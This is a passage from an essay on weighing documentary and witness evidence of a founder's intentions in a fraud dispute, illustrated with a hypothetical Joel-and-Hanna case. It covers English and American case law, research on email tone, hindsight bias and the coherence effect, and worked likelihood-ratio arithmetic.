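Hanna would probably introduce the third entry, which comes close to proving fraud, and leave out the second. Joel needs the second but can get it admitted only indirectly. If he has forgotten the conversation, he can try Rule 803(5), but then he must admit to the jury that he doesn't remember it. If Hanna's lawyer accuses him of inventing "for now" after she sued, he can use the entry to show that he gave the same account before he had any reason to invent it. If she has already shown the jury part of that page, he can ask for the rest under Rule 106, which covers anything that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time.

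A founder's diary entry about his own intentions might be hard to admit under Rule 803(3), the hearsay exception for statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time. Ninth Circuit judges consider whether the writer had time to reflect and so to misrepresent his thoughts. A founder who writes "I am entirely sincere about this" at midnight, after a dinner about money, has had a few hours to reflect.

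In a trial like *Musk v. Altman*, where one side had obtained Brockman's personal notes, the jury may see mainly the diary entries that the author would least like to read out. Letting the opponent introduce entries more freely than the author is fair in one respect, since the author can testify to explain them, while the opponent could not cross-examine a notebook. But jurors should not assume that the entries they have seen are typical of the rest.

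### From Gestmin to Kogan

English judges, who see nearly all the evidence, have argued instead about how much weight to give it. The debate starts from Leggatt's judgment in *Gestmin* (2013), an investor's claim against the bank Credit Suisse, and Robert Sharp's *Evidence based on recollection* reprints the relevant passage. Leggatt advises placing little if any reliance on what witnesses recall of conversations, for reasons that concern litigation as well as memory. A witness has a stake in the outcome or some loyalty to a party, and after months of preparation with lawyers, the testimony rests more on the documents than on the original experience. A judge who relies on that testimony is partly relying on the documents at second hand, and might as well read them directly.

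Leggatt kept a role for witnesses. Cross-examining them tests the documents, and shows the judge something of their personality, motives and working habits.

Private messages are especially important in this approach. In *Simetra Global Assets Ltd & Anor v Ikon Finance Ltd & Ors* (Males, 2019), the English Court of Appeal considered letters from Ikon, a trading company, confirming that two investment funds held about $292 million in their accounts. The money did not exist. Ikon said it had only been confirming balances in demonstration accounts, which people use to practice trading with imaginary money. But Ikon had opened demonstration accounts in the funds' names the day before the first letter, with balances precise to the cent. An employee who received the request for confirmation forwarded it to a senior colleague and suggested they speak first. The trial judge cleared Ikon of dishonesty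 in a 13-page judgment that barely discussed such documents.

Males ordered a new trial. He wrote that contemporaneous documents, especially internal emails and instant messages, help show people's motives and states of mind as well as what happened. In internal messages, he wrote, "a witness's guard is down and their true thoughts are plain to see." A judge who rejects documents that look convincing must explain why. Males did not make this a rule of law, and people with their guard down also boast, vent and joke.

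Two months later the Court of Appeal corrected a judge who had taken *Gestmin* too far. Nicholas Martin wrote the screenplay for the film *Florence Foster Jenkins* while he was in a relationship with Julia Kogan, an opera singer, who claimed to be its co-author. The trial judge read Leggatt as warning him against relying on recollections at all, and decided against her. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019) the appeal judges called this a serious error. Their reasons, which the barrister Andy Lane reproduces, were that *Gestmin* did not lay down a general principle, and that a judge must make findings on all the evidence and explain why he disbelieves sworn testimony. They added that Leggatt had been writing about commercial cases. Two people who live together and discuss ideas will not document each exchange, so the absence of documents was no reason to doubt Kogan. At the retrial, in 2021, the judge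 found that she was a joint author and entitled to 20 percent.

Founders fall somewhere between these cases. They send each other thousands of emails, as companies do, but they also talk in shared flats, over meals and on car journeys. A fact-finder should expect a good record of their fundraising and a poor record of what they promised each other in person.

The court in *Kogan* approved a warning Judge Gore had given in *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019), a birth injury case. The mother said she had asked for a caesarean section, but a doctor's note from 12 days before the birth recorded that she was "keen" for an induced labor. Gore objected that judges were repeating Leggatt's remarks about memory without expert evidence, and that the accuracy of the document in *Gestmin* had not been in dispute, whereas in *CXB* it was the whole issue. He still preferred the note,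 because the mother's account had changed between her written statement and her oral evidence. Nobody had recorded a wish for a caesarean anywhere else either, although her own maternity record had a box for it.

In *Memory and the documentary record in cases involving disputes of fact*, Beeton (2019) defends Leggatt. He points out that Gore himself assumed that an honest witness with a firm, clear recollection could be wrong, which is the central point of *Gestmin*. Judges will always rely on some view of how memory works, and the parties can challenge it only if the judge states it. This is a good argument for Leggatt's openness about his reasons, but it doesn't justify his advice to rely almost wholly on documents, which Beeton reads more narrowly than many judges did.

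### The careful note that was wrong

Popplewell raises a different objection. A witness writes a note after taking in the event, so the note repeats any mistake the witness made in understanding it. He says such mistakes affect the record "every bit as much" as later failures of memory affect testimony. The year after his lecture, a judge had to decide whether a record contained a mistake of this kind.

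Monarch was a British airline in financial trouble, and Wirecard, a German bank, processed its card payments. If Monarch collapsed, Wirecard would have to refund passengers who had paid for flights they had not taken. In October 2016 Monarch announced an investment of £165 million, apparently from its owner, the private equity firm Greybull Capital. But most of the money came from the aircraft maker Boeing. Under a new deal for 30 aircraft, Boeing paid this money to Petrol Jersey, the company through which Greybull's investors owned Monarch, and Petrol Jersey put it into the airline. Only about £10 million was the investors' own.

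On 17 October Monarch's managers and Greybull's founder, Marc Meyohas, met Wirecard in Munich. Martin Hilz of Wirecard took handwritten notes, spoke briefly to one colleague afterwards, and emailed a page-and-a-half summary to others at the bank the next day. He wrote that Boeing "did not contribute capital to Monarch or provide capital to Greybull Capital", and that Greybull's money came entirely from its owners' assets, which he called the "Family Investment Pool". Colleagues who had been at the meeting thanked him, and one added details but did not correct this part. In December Wirecard agreed terms that raised its maximum unsecured exposure from £12 million to £43 million, plus a buffer. Monarch failed the following October, and the *Financial Times* reported Boeing's role within a week.

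Wirecard's claim for fraud came to trial in 2024, nearly eight years after the meeting. Both sides accepted that if Meyohas had said what Hilz recorded, he had knowingly lied. In *Rechtsanwalt Dr Michael Jaffé & Anor v Greybull Capital LLP & Ors* (Cockerill, 2024), the judge had to choose between two witnesses whom she considered equally honest. One was Hilz, who was precise and readily conceded fair points. The other was Christopher Bennett, Monarch's former finance chief, who no longer had any link to Greybull. He was sure that nobody had said anything untrue, because he would have remembered feeling "really uncomfortable". Neither could remember much without the documents.

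Cockerill found that the crucial lines of the note were wrong, despite strong reasons to trust it. A meticulous man had written it within a day from notes made in the room, before anyone had a reason to argue about it, and Greybull accepted that almost all of it was accurate.

Her best evidence was a script that Greybull and Monarch had agreed before the meeting for talking to card processors. It included the sentence "Despite confusing press reports, Boeing have not provided equity or loans to Monarch," which was literally true but easy to misunderstand. If Meyohas used that line at the meeting, only a small change in wording would have produced the version in Hilz's email. Three days after the meeting, Meyohas suggested dropping the Boeing line from the script, and Monarch's chief executive replied that it had been useful in that week's meetings.

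Cockerill also considered what each side had wanted from the day. Wirecard's agenda and emails were about loans, collateral and its share of Monarch's business. It had already resumed paying Monarch, and nobody had told Greybull that the original source of the money mattered. She thought Meyohas could tell "a good lie" in business if he felt he needed to, but that he had no reason to tell this one in front of colleagues who knew the truth. He was more likely to give a subtle answer that an optimist would misread. He probably said something about families, since he often described Greybull's investors that way, and "a pool of family investors" would have been accurate.

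Hilz was working in his second language from sketchy notes of a long meeting. Cockerill concluded that Hilz had interpreted what he heard in light of Wirecard's own agenda, and that writing it down had made a small but significant error permanent.

Parts of this reasoning are open to question. Cockerill relied on her view that Bennett or the chief executive would have quietly corrected a lie, which is a guess about how employees behave in front of their boss. Hilz may also have understood Meyohas the way Meyohas hoped he would. Cockerill herself wrote that the script "told half the truth". The claim failed because Wirecard had to prove particular false statements and had not brought a case based on a misleading impression.

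The law firm Reed Smith concludes that companies should finalize clear notes as soon as possible after a meeting. Hilz more or less did that, but he did not send the summary to Bennett, who would have spotted the line about Boeing. A note that the other side saw at the time and did not object to is much better evidence than one that circulated only among friends.

### Reading tone

Even when a document records the author's exact words, a reader can mistake how the author meant them. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and two colleagues had people send a partner serious and sarcastic statements about everyday subjects. The partner had to say which were which, so guessing would be right half the time. Senders expected their partners to get about 78 percent right, whether by email or by voice. Partners got about 75 percent right by voice but 56 percent by email,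 where they thought they had got about 90 percent right.

If readers are equally accurate with sarcastic and serious statements, a reader's impression that an email is sarcastic has a likelihood ratio of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.3. That is barely higher than the 1.2 for judging whether someone is lying by watching them. Hearing the statement in a voice recording would raise the ratio to about 3.

The researchers think writers are overconfident because they hear the intended tone in their heads and cannot imagine the words without it. Writers became less overconfident when they had to read their sentences aloud in the opposite tone. A fact-finder could try the same exercise on Joel's "Completely with you on keeping it open", which can be read either as a solemn commitment or as a cheerful thank-you note.

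Knowing the writer of an email may not help much in interpreting it. In *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (2017), Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger found that friends were no better than strangers at identifying the emotions in each other's emails, and that readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This is relevant to testimony such as "I've known Joel for ten years and I know what he meant."

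These experiments probably understate how well a court can do. The subjects judged short messages, while a court may have the whole thread, the reply, and evidence of what both people did next. Sarcasm is also much rarer in business email than in experiments that deliberately include it. But jurors should therefore rely mainly on the surrounding evidence, and very little on their own sense of a message's tone.

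### What is not on the page

The surrounding evidence is often incomplete, because people answer an email by telephone or write "as discussed" about a discussion nobody recorded. Joel's email the morning after the dinner would read differently if Hanna had written first to ask, "You're happy to keep it open for the first few years?"

Lawyers then choose what to show. If Joel sent 20,000 messages over eight years, and wrote one in a thousand carelessly enough to look bad out of context, Hanna's lawyer could show 20 damaging messages even if Joel was entirely honest. The number of damaging messages therefore means little without the number searched. It helps to check whether a damaging message matches what Joel usually wrote about openness or stands alone.

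The absence of a written record is evidence only if someone would have been expected to write one. The empty box in the mother's maternity record counted against her because the box was there to record that information. Blue's failure to mention £15 million for eleven months counted against him because he hardly knew Ashley. Kogan's lack of documents did not count against her. Hanna's failure to write "always" in an email is closer to Kogan's case, since Hanna thought she was dealing with a friend, although $200,000 is a lot of money to send on the basis of the words "keeping it open".

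When a party has destroyed a document, the judge or jury may be entitled to assume that it would have hurt that party's case. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting. Modern American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic messages. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavorable only if the party lost them with the intent to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), Google had left employees to decide whether to preserve chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The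 judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google.

Such an inference should be limited to what the missing material probably contained. If Joel wiped his messages with his brother after receiving Hanna's letter of claim, a fact-finder could reasonably conclude that they contained something damaging about his plans to sell. The deletion would not establish what he said at dinner. If his phone had been set since 2015 to delete every message after 30 days, the absence of messages from 2016 would not be evidence of what happened that year.

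### Written for the record, or invented

People write some documents because they expect a court or similar audience to read them. A founder who sees a quarrel coming may write, "Just confirming that, as we always agreed, the design stays open." This email is good evidence that the founder made the claim on that date, but it does little to prove an earlier agreement unless the recipient replied and accepted it. For this reason, Lord Bingham, quoted by Beeton, valued letters from "well before there was any breath of dispute".

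A document written to influence its audience can still be useful evidence, depending on what the fact-finder uses it to prove. Greybull's script was an excellent source on what Meyohas was likely to say, though a poor one on where Monarch's money came from, because its writers wanted to keep Boeing in the background.

Forgery is the extreme case. The 2008 paper that launched Bitcoin appeared under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, who has never been reliably identified. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Nakamoto and brought lawsuits based on that claim. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the English High Court to declare that he was not. Wright's claim was about authorship and private work years earlier, and he supported it with drafts, notes and old computer files, the sort of material that judges like.

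In *COPA v Wright* (2024), part of which is reprinted in 3willows' *Evidence*, the judge, James Mellor, commented on *Gestmin* and *Simetra*. He said the court must first be satisfied that supposedly contemporaneous documents are reliable, which is harder when forgery is alleged. He found that Wright was not Nakamoto and had forged documents on a grand scale. Wright's handwritten minutes of a 2007 meeting were on a notepad design that the manufacturer did not produce until later. He also relied on files that he said were the source of the Bitcoin paper, but an online service's editing history showed that he had been working on them in late 2023, weeks before the trial.

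A judge who applied *Gestmin* mechanically would have struggled here, because the documents themselves were forged. Evidence outside Wright's control, held by a stationery maker and a software company, exposed them. Most founding disputes will not involve forgery on this scale, and an email is hard to fake when both sides have a copy. The risk is greater with a diary, a note to self or a file that only one person has kept. Admission in an American court does little to show that a document is genuine, because the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is.

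### A procedure for one document

A fact-finder can ask the same six questions about any email, note or diary entry. Here they are applied to the message Joel sent his brother in the second version of the case: "Told her it stays open forever. She won't invest otherwise. We sell the day it works."

1. **Author.** Who wrote it, and how did they know? Joel was reporting his own words and his own plan, so there was less room for misunderstanding than when Hilz reported Meyohas. He could only guess at Hanna's reasons for investing.
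2. **Audience.** Who was going to read it? Joel had no reason to be careful with his brother, but he may have wanted to impress him.
3. **Purpose.** What was the message for? If the brother was lending Joel money and wanted to know when he would get it back, "we sell the day it works" might be reassurance for him and not a plan. Their other messages should show this.
4. **Timing.** When did he write it? It was the same night, years before any dispute and before there was anything to sell. That rules out hindsight, though not a mistake about what he had just said.
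5. **Completeness.** What came before and after? The fact-finder needs the brother's reply and whatever Joel wrote about the design in the following months. If the brother answered "very funny", that matters.
6. **Authenticity.** Is it genuine, and is the date right? The brother's phone should hold a matching copy. If there is any doubt, this question comes first, because the answers to the other five are worthless if somebody typed the message in 2024.

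## Inferring intention from the whole record

Few claimants have a message as revealing as the one Joel sent to his brother. More often the fact-finder has a handful of ambiguous emails, some colleagues' recollections and the knowledge of how things turned out, and must use these to reach a finding such as "Joel did not mean to keep his promise when he made it." In theory this means weighing each item by its likelihood ratio, but in practice people mostly work out a story from the evidence.

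### Turning evidence into a story

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, showed people from jury pools a film of a murder trial and then interviewed them. The defendant had stabbed a man after a quarrel in a bar. The interviewees retold the events as a story, and they had inferred about 45 percent of its content, including what the defendant wanted and planned, rather than heard it in the testimony.

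Those inferences depended on the jurors' backgrounds. Jurors could suppose that the defendant had gone home to fetch his knife, which suggests premeditation, or that he always carried one. According to the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, conventional upper-middle-class jurors were very likely to assume that he had gone home for it, while working-class jurors more readily accepted that he would routinely carry a knife. Likewise, a juror who has raised money from investors may read Joel's "completely with you" as ordinary politeness, while one who hasn't may read it as a pledge.

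Judges fill gaps in the same way when they rely on what they call "inherent probabilities". Popplewell thinks commercial judges and arbitrators may overreach when they say how a person would have behaved. Bingham had warned that an English judge might understand a Lloyd's insurance broker but should be much less sure about a Nigerian merchant, and Popplewell isn't confident that judges understand even the broker.

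In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington argue that jurors favor the story that accounts for more of the evidence (coverage) and is more coherent, meaning that it is free of contradictions, fits what they know about the world, and has all its parts. A juror who finds only one coherent story will be confident in it, and one who finds two should be less confident in either, a principle they call uniqueness. Motives and goals hold the events together, so a story that relies on coincidence seems incomplete.

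This favors Hanna's fraud claim, because "Joel always planned to sell" explains the dinner, the "open for now" email and the sale with a single motive. In the rival account, he meant what he said, gradually lost interest in openness for reasons he barely noticed, and then got a good offer. That account is less tidy, but people often change their minds that way. Adding claims about what Joel secretly wanted can also make a story more convincing, even though each one can only make the whole story less probable.

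An explanation can fit the evidence very well and still be false. Popplewell represented the owners of the *Zinovia*, who were accused of sinking the ship for the insurance. As he tells it, an unqualified chief officer whom the owners had just flown out ran the ship gently aground in front of a lighthouse on a calm, clear night, and the salvage crew found the seawater inlet valves open. After a 44-day trial, Bingham found that nobody had sunk it on purpose. The three people on the bridge had no common language, so nobody understood the lookout's warnings until it was too late. Deliberately grounding the ship at that spot would have taken far more skill than the chief officer had.

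The order in which jurors hear evidence also affects which story they build. OnFiction (2011), a website about the psychology of fiction, describes an experiment in which Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of its story and the defense's was given witness by witness, 78 percent of people voted guilty. With the arrangement reversed, 31 percent did. In a founding dispute, whichever side can lay out ten years of emails as a continuous narrative has a similar advantage.

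### How mixed evidence comes to point one way

People also change their view of the evidence while making up their minds. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) had students play the judge in an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company in financial trouble, sued an investor named Smith, who had posted a negative message about it online shortly before its share price collapsed. Each side made six arguments. They disagreed about Smith's motive, with Quest claiming that he was vindictive and Smith that he wanted to protect other investors. They also disagreed about whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which cannot.

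Before they heard of the case, the students rated arguments like those in the case but set in unrelated contexts. They then read the case, were told to wait to decide until another judge had ruled on a similar one, and rated the arguments again. After giving a verdict, they rated the arguments a third time.

The case was closely balanced, with 49 percent finding for Quest and 51 percent for Smith. Yet 93 percent were at least moderately confident in their verdict. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average gap between the ratings of future Quest supporters and future Smith supporters was 0.80 before they read the case, 2.23 after they read it and 2.55 after the verdict. Most of the shift therefore came before anyone had committed to a decision. It occurred in all six disputes, so people who came to think Smith was vindictive also tended to think the internet resembled a newspaper.

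Two further experiments produced shifts of about the same size in students who did not know they would have to decide anything. Some were trying to memorize the arguments, and others expected to explain them to another student. In an earlier study, summarized in the 2001 article, Holyoak and Simon changed one argument to favor one side. People's views of the other arguments shifted with it, even when those arguments had little or nothing to do with the one that changed. Afterwards, people had trouble recalling their original views.

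The participants were students reading three pages in half an hour, and some of the shift in their views was reasonable, because a vindictive investor is more likely to have posted something unfounded. But his motive has no bearing on what the internet resembles. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read describe the general pattern, in which arguments for the favored conclusion seem to grow stronger and those against it weaker.

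Suppose jurors learn that Joel once lied to a supplier about a delivery date. This is weak evidence about the dinner. But if it turns them against him, they may also read "completely with you" as flattery, "open for now" as a slip and the sale as the end of a plan. They will then think they have four separate pieces of evidence against him, when the lie has changed how they read the other three, so their confidence is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

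Even judges find it difficult to disregard a piece of evidence once they have seen it. In *Misjudging*, Guthrie (2007) describes an experiment he and two colleagues ran on a case much like Hanna's. Jones, a consultant, claimed that over breakfast the owner of a film studio had offered him a producer credit. The only document was a short letter promising him whatever the parties had agreed at that breakfast, and a waitress thought she had overheard them discussing the credit. Of 45 judges who saw only this evidence, 25 found for Jones.

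Other judges first had to rule on whether the studio could use a recording of Jones talking to his lawyer, in which he admitted he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Twenty-four judges ruled the tape privileged and so should have ignored it, but only 7 of them found for Jones. On the facts of the experiment, those who rejected his claim were right, because he had not asked for the credit, but they were still relying on evidence they had just excluded.

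### Counting the same evidence once

Agreement between witnesses can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that after hearing the main evidence, a fact-finder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Joel was already planning in 2016 to sell the design. Three former colleagues then testify that this was his plan. Each colleague's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2.

A chance of 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7. If the three witnesses are independent, the fact-finder multiplies the odds by 2 three times:

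3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/7, which is a probability of 24/31, or about 77 percent.

Now suppose that none of them heard it from Joel. All three read the same email, in which the company's first accountant wrote that Joel "will sell as soon as it works." Once the fact-finder has counted the email, the second and third witnesses add nothing:

3/7 × 2 = 6/7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 46 percent.

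So the claim succeeds under the first assumption and fails under the second, although the jury hears the same testimony from the same three people. Most real cases fall between the two.

| Where the three witnesses got their belief | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that Joel planned to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a separate conversation with Joel | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 77 percent |
| One from Joel, the others partly from him and partly from office talk | 2 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 3.4 | 59 percent |
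| All from the accountant's email | 2 | 46 percent |

If the starting probability is 30 percent, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of just over 2.3 to raise it above 50 percent. A little independent knowledge from the second and third witnesses is therefore enough, and it is worth the lawyers' time to find out whether they have any. This arithmetic explains Popplewell's warning about witnesses who have all read the same document.

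The witnesses may no longer know where their belief came from, but shared mistakes can help reveal the source. If the accountant's email dated the first talk of a sale to March 2016, when it took place in May, and all three witnesses say March, they probably all depend on the email. If one of them gives a detail that could only have come from Joel, that suggests the witness has some knowledge independent of the email. The fact-finder should also ask how the accountant knew, because if she was guessing, even a ratio of 2 is too high.

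### Knowing how it turned out

Everyone in the courtroom knows that Joel sold the design. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgments of how likely it was. He gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. Students who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. Groups told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate also rated the result they were given as more likely. In a second experiment he asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, and the effect remained.

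Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) attributes it to people not realizing how much learning the outcome has changed their view. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original experiments, with 890 people, and two failures. The wider literature is more consistent. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) cites two reviews, of 122 and 95 studies, that found an effect but rated it small, or small to medium. By the older review's estimate, knowing the outcome of an unfamiliar case would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people. That could easily change the result of a close case but is unlikely to affect an easy one.

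Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, had American federal magistrate judges read about a prisoner's appeal against a penalty for bringing baseless claims. Some learned that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, some that it had canceled it, and some that it had ordered a lesser one. All then said which of the three results had been most likely.

| What the judges learned | Said that upholding the penalty was the most likely result |
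|---|---|
| The appeal court upheld it | 81.5 percent |
| The appeal court canceled it | 27.8 percent |
| The appeal court ordered a lesser one | 40.4 percent |

Judges have done better in other tests, and they may be less prone to hindsight bias than jurors. Wittlin reports a study of 900 judges who were just as likely to approve a police search whether or not they knew what it had turned up. In another experiment, mock jurors judged a railroad that had kept running on a hazardous track. A third said beforehand that it should stop, and two-thirds of those who knew about an accident called it reckless. Among judges the figures were 15 and 25 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found hindsight bias in judges' findings of negligence.

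There is less evidence about arbitrators. Franck and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, tested 262 international arbitrators at a conference in Miami. Like judges, the arbitrators often decided by intuition and were influenced by irrelevant numbers and by the way a problem was worded. They performed about as well as judges where the two groups could be compared. The study's five hypotheses did not include hindsight bias, so it did not measure that bias directly, but its results give no reason to expect that arbitrators escape it.

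None of these experiments had people judge whether a promise was a lie, but hindsight bias could affect that judgment too. In 2019 "the design is open for now" might have struck Hanna as a cautious remark to an investor. To a juror who knows about the sale, it seems to reveal the speaker's real intention. The doctoral dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that biased authors write more distorted accounts, and that reading one can increase the reader's own hindsight bias. Jurors in a founding dispute hear at least one such account in the opening speeches.

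### When the outcome is fair evidence

A fact-finder should not ignore the sale altogether. Wittlin argues that an outcome is evidence to the extent that one side's account was more likely than the other's to produce it. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot a driver who, the officer said, had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters replied that this fact helped show what movement the driver had made and whether the officer was telling the truth about it.

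The same reasoning gives a rough value to Joel's sale as evidence. If he had planned all along to sell, there was perhaps a 90 percent chance that he would do so once the test worked. If he had been sincere, there was perhaps a 60 percent chance that he would still sell when a large supplier offered a fortune. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which would raise a 20 percent suspicion to about 27 percent. The numbers are guesses, but they fit Grodin's rule in *Tenzer* that a broken promise alone does not prove fraud. A sale arranged within weeks of receiving Hanna's money would be much stronger evidence, because a sincere founder would hardly ever do that.

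### Bad results look intended

People are also more likely to call a bad result intentional than a good one. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new program will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and approves the program. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story, except that the program would help the environment, and only 23 percent of them said he helped it intentionally.

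In both versions, the chairman wants profit and is indifferent to the rest. Researchers now call the difference in people's judgments the Knobe effect. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with people in dozens of countries, also found a large effect. A 2017 survey by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde found that professional judges were also affected, and that the worse the outcome, the more inclined they were to call it intentional.

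Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think blame distorts people's judgment. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally. Even on his view, the word "intentionally" is a bad guide to what Joel meant to do when he made his promise.

Suppose Joel sold the rights because he wanted the money, knowing that poor towns would no longer be able to copy the test. Jurors may well say that he intentionally shut them out. If the supplier had instead used its factories to give the test away to millions of people, they would probably not say that he intentionally helped them. Yet his state of mind in 2024 is much the same in both cases, and his state of mind in 2016 is identical. Jurors could go from "he knew this would happen" to "he meant it to happen", and from there to "he always meant it to happen." Knobe's experiments are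 evidence only for the first step. Hindsight would encourage the second, and a lawyer accusing a founder of betraying a mission would have reason to encourage both.

### A lie, a change of mind or mixed motives

Three explanations could fit Joel's broken promise. He may have planned to sell when he made it, or he may have meant to keep the design open and changed his mind later. Or he may have had mixed motives from the start, wanting an open design, Hanna's money and eventually a fortune, without working out what he would do if he could not have all three.

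Mixed motives are probably the most common of the three, and the easiest to mistake for fraud. Joel could have wanted to be rich, and made the promise partly to get Hanna's investment, while still intending to keep it. A private reservation is a harder case. If Joel said "always" while thinking "unless someone offers me ten million", Hanna's lawyer can argue that he never intended to do what he promised. But if he had never thought about such an offer, he had no hidden intention.

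Much of the evidence in these cases, such as a greedy remark or the sale itself, fits all three accounts. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Evidence | Planned to sell in 2016 | Changed his mind later | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft license agreement dated before the dinner | Expected | Surprising | Possible, if he was exploring options |
| Joel turns down a good licensing offer in 2017 | Surprising, unless he was waiting for a better one | Expected | Possible |
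| Openness costs the company a contract, and he accepts the loss | Surprising | Expected before the change | Possible while the cost is small |
| His private messages change after an identifiable event, such as a cash crisis | No reason to expect it | Expected | Usually a change of emphasis |
| He tells Hanna one thing and his lawyer another in the same week | Expected | Surprising until he has changed his mind | Possible, if he was telling each what they wanted to hear |

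The most useful evidence is of choices Joel made against his own interests. Turning down money is better evidence of his intentions than talking about openness, especially if nobody was watching. A founder who planned to deceive would have talked about openness too.

A lie can also come after a sincere promise. If Joel decided in 2019 to sell and told Hanna in 2020 that nothing had changed, he may have committed fraud in 2020 but not in 2016. She would then need to show what she did, or refrained from doing, because of the 2020 assurance. She could not point to her decision to invest her savings, because she made it in 2016.

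### How often judges and juries agree

Nobody can check a verdict about what a founder was thinking, so researchers have looked at whether different fact-finders reach the same answer. *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, covers 3,576 American criminal trials in which the judge recorded how he or she would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the trials, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the project's civil cases, they agreed about liability at nearly the same rate, and neither was much more likely to favor the claimant. In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the criminal study with more than 300 trials in four places and found agreement in about three-quarters.

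The 78 percent agreement rate suggests that juries do not decide at random and that judges do not decide very differently from them, but it does not show that either is right. When judge and jury disagree about guilt or liability, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 22 percent means that their average accuracy cannot be above 89 percent. If their errors were independent, 78 percent agreement would imply that each was right about 87 percent of the time. But they hear the same witnesses and lawyers, know how events turned out, and are open to the same biases. If they were wrong together in 20 percent of cases and right together in 58 percent, they would still agree 78 percent of the time, but their average accuracy would be only 69 percent.

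Two fact-finders who make the same mistake for the same reason do not confirm each other. The three witnesses raised the same problem.

Discussion among jurors can improve on their individual judgments. In four experiments, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2015) had people watch others lie or tell the truth. Small groups who discussed what they saw were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for individuals, mostly because the groups caught more lies. Counting votes without discussion did not produce the gain, so people were evidently learning something from one another. If accuracy were the same for lies and truths, a group's opinion that a witness was lying would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for one person's. The improvement is small, and it comes from short recordings with no other evidence to consider.

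After a three-week trial, jurors begin deliberating with their stories of what happened largely formed. Wittlin, citing Kalven and Zeisel, notes that the side with a majority on the first ballot typically wins. Deliberation can correct one juror's misreading of an email if another juror read it properly, but it is less likely to correct a bias they all share.

### What helps

Warning people about bias does little, partly because they think the warning applies to somebody else. When Guthrie and his colleagues asked 155 magistrate judges about their reversal rates, nearly 88 percent said that appeal courts reversed them less often than at least half of the judges in the room.

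The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to consider how things might have turned out differently. Wittlin reports that this markedly reduced the bias in most studies that tried it, though it worked best when people had to write the alternatives down or assign them probabilities. In one experiment, mock jurors learned that an auditor had called a company stable six months before it failed. They judged the auditor less harshly after estimating the chances of two other scenarios in which the company survived. In Hanna's case, a judge could write out the account in which Joel was sincere as fully as the one in which he was deceitful, then look for evidence that only one of them explains. A good defense lawyer already prompts jurors to consider some alternatives, and Wittlin thinks courts should take that into account when they decide whether a jury can safely hear about an outcome.

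It may also help to ask separately what someone intended and whether they broke their word. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people gave a known outcome an average probability of 59 percent, then 49 percent when researchers asked them to judge it as if they did not know it. The drop was as large as the usual hindsight effect. A verdict form could therefore put the question "On the evening of the dinner, did Joel intend to keep the design open?" before the question of whether he broke his word.

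Keeping the outcome from the jury until it has decided about intention would be more thorough, and some courts hear cases in stages. But this is hard to arrange in a founding dispute, because jurors can guess why Hanna is suing. A judge or arbitrator sitting alone can come closer by reading the documents in date order, stopping at the night of the dinner, and noting what they suggest so far. The note must be written down because people in the coherence experiments could not recall their earlier views. If a privileged or otherwise inadmissible document turns up, a different judge should rule on it, so that the one who decides the facts never reads it.

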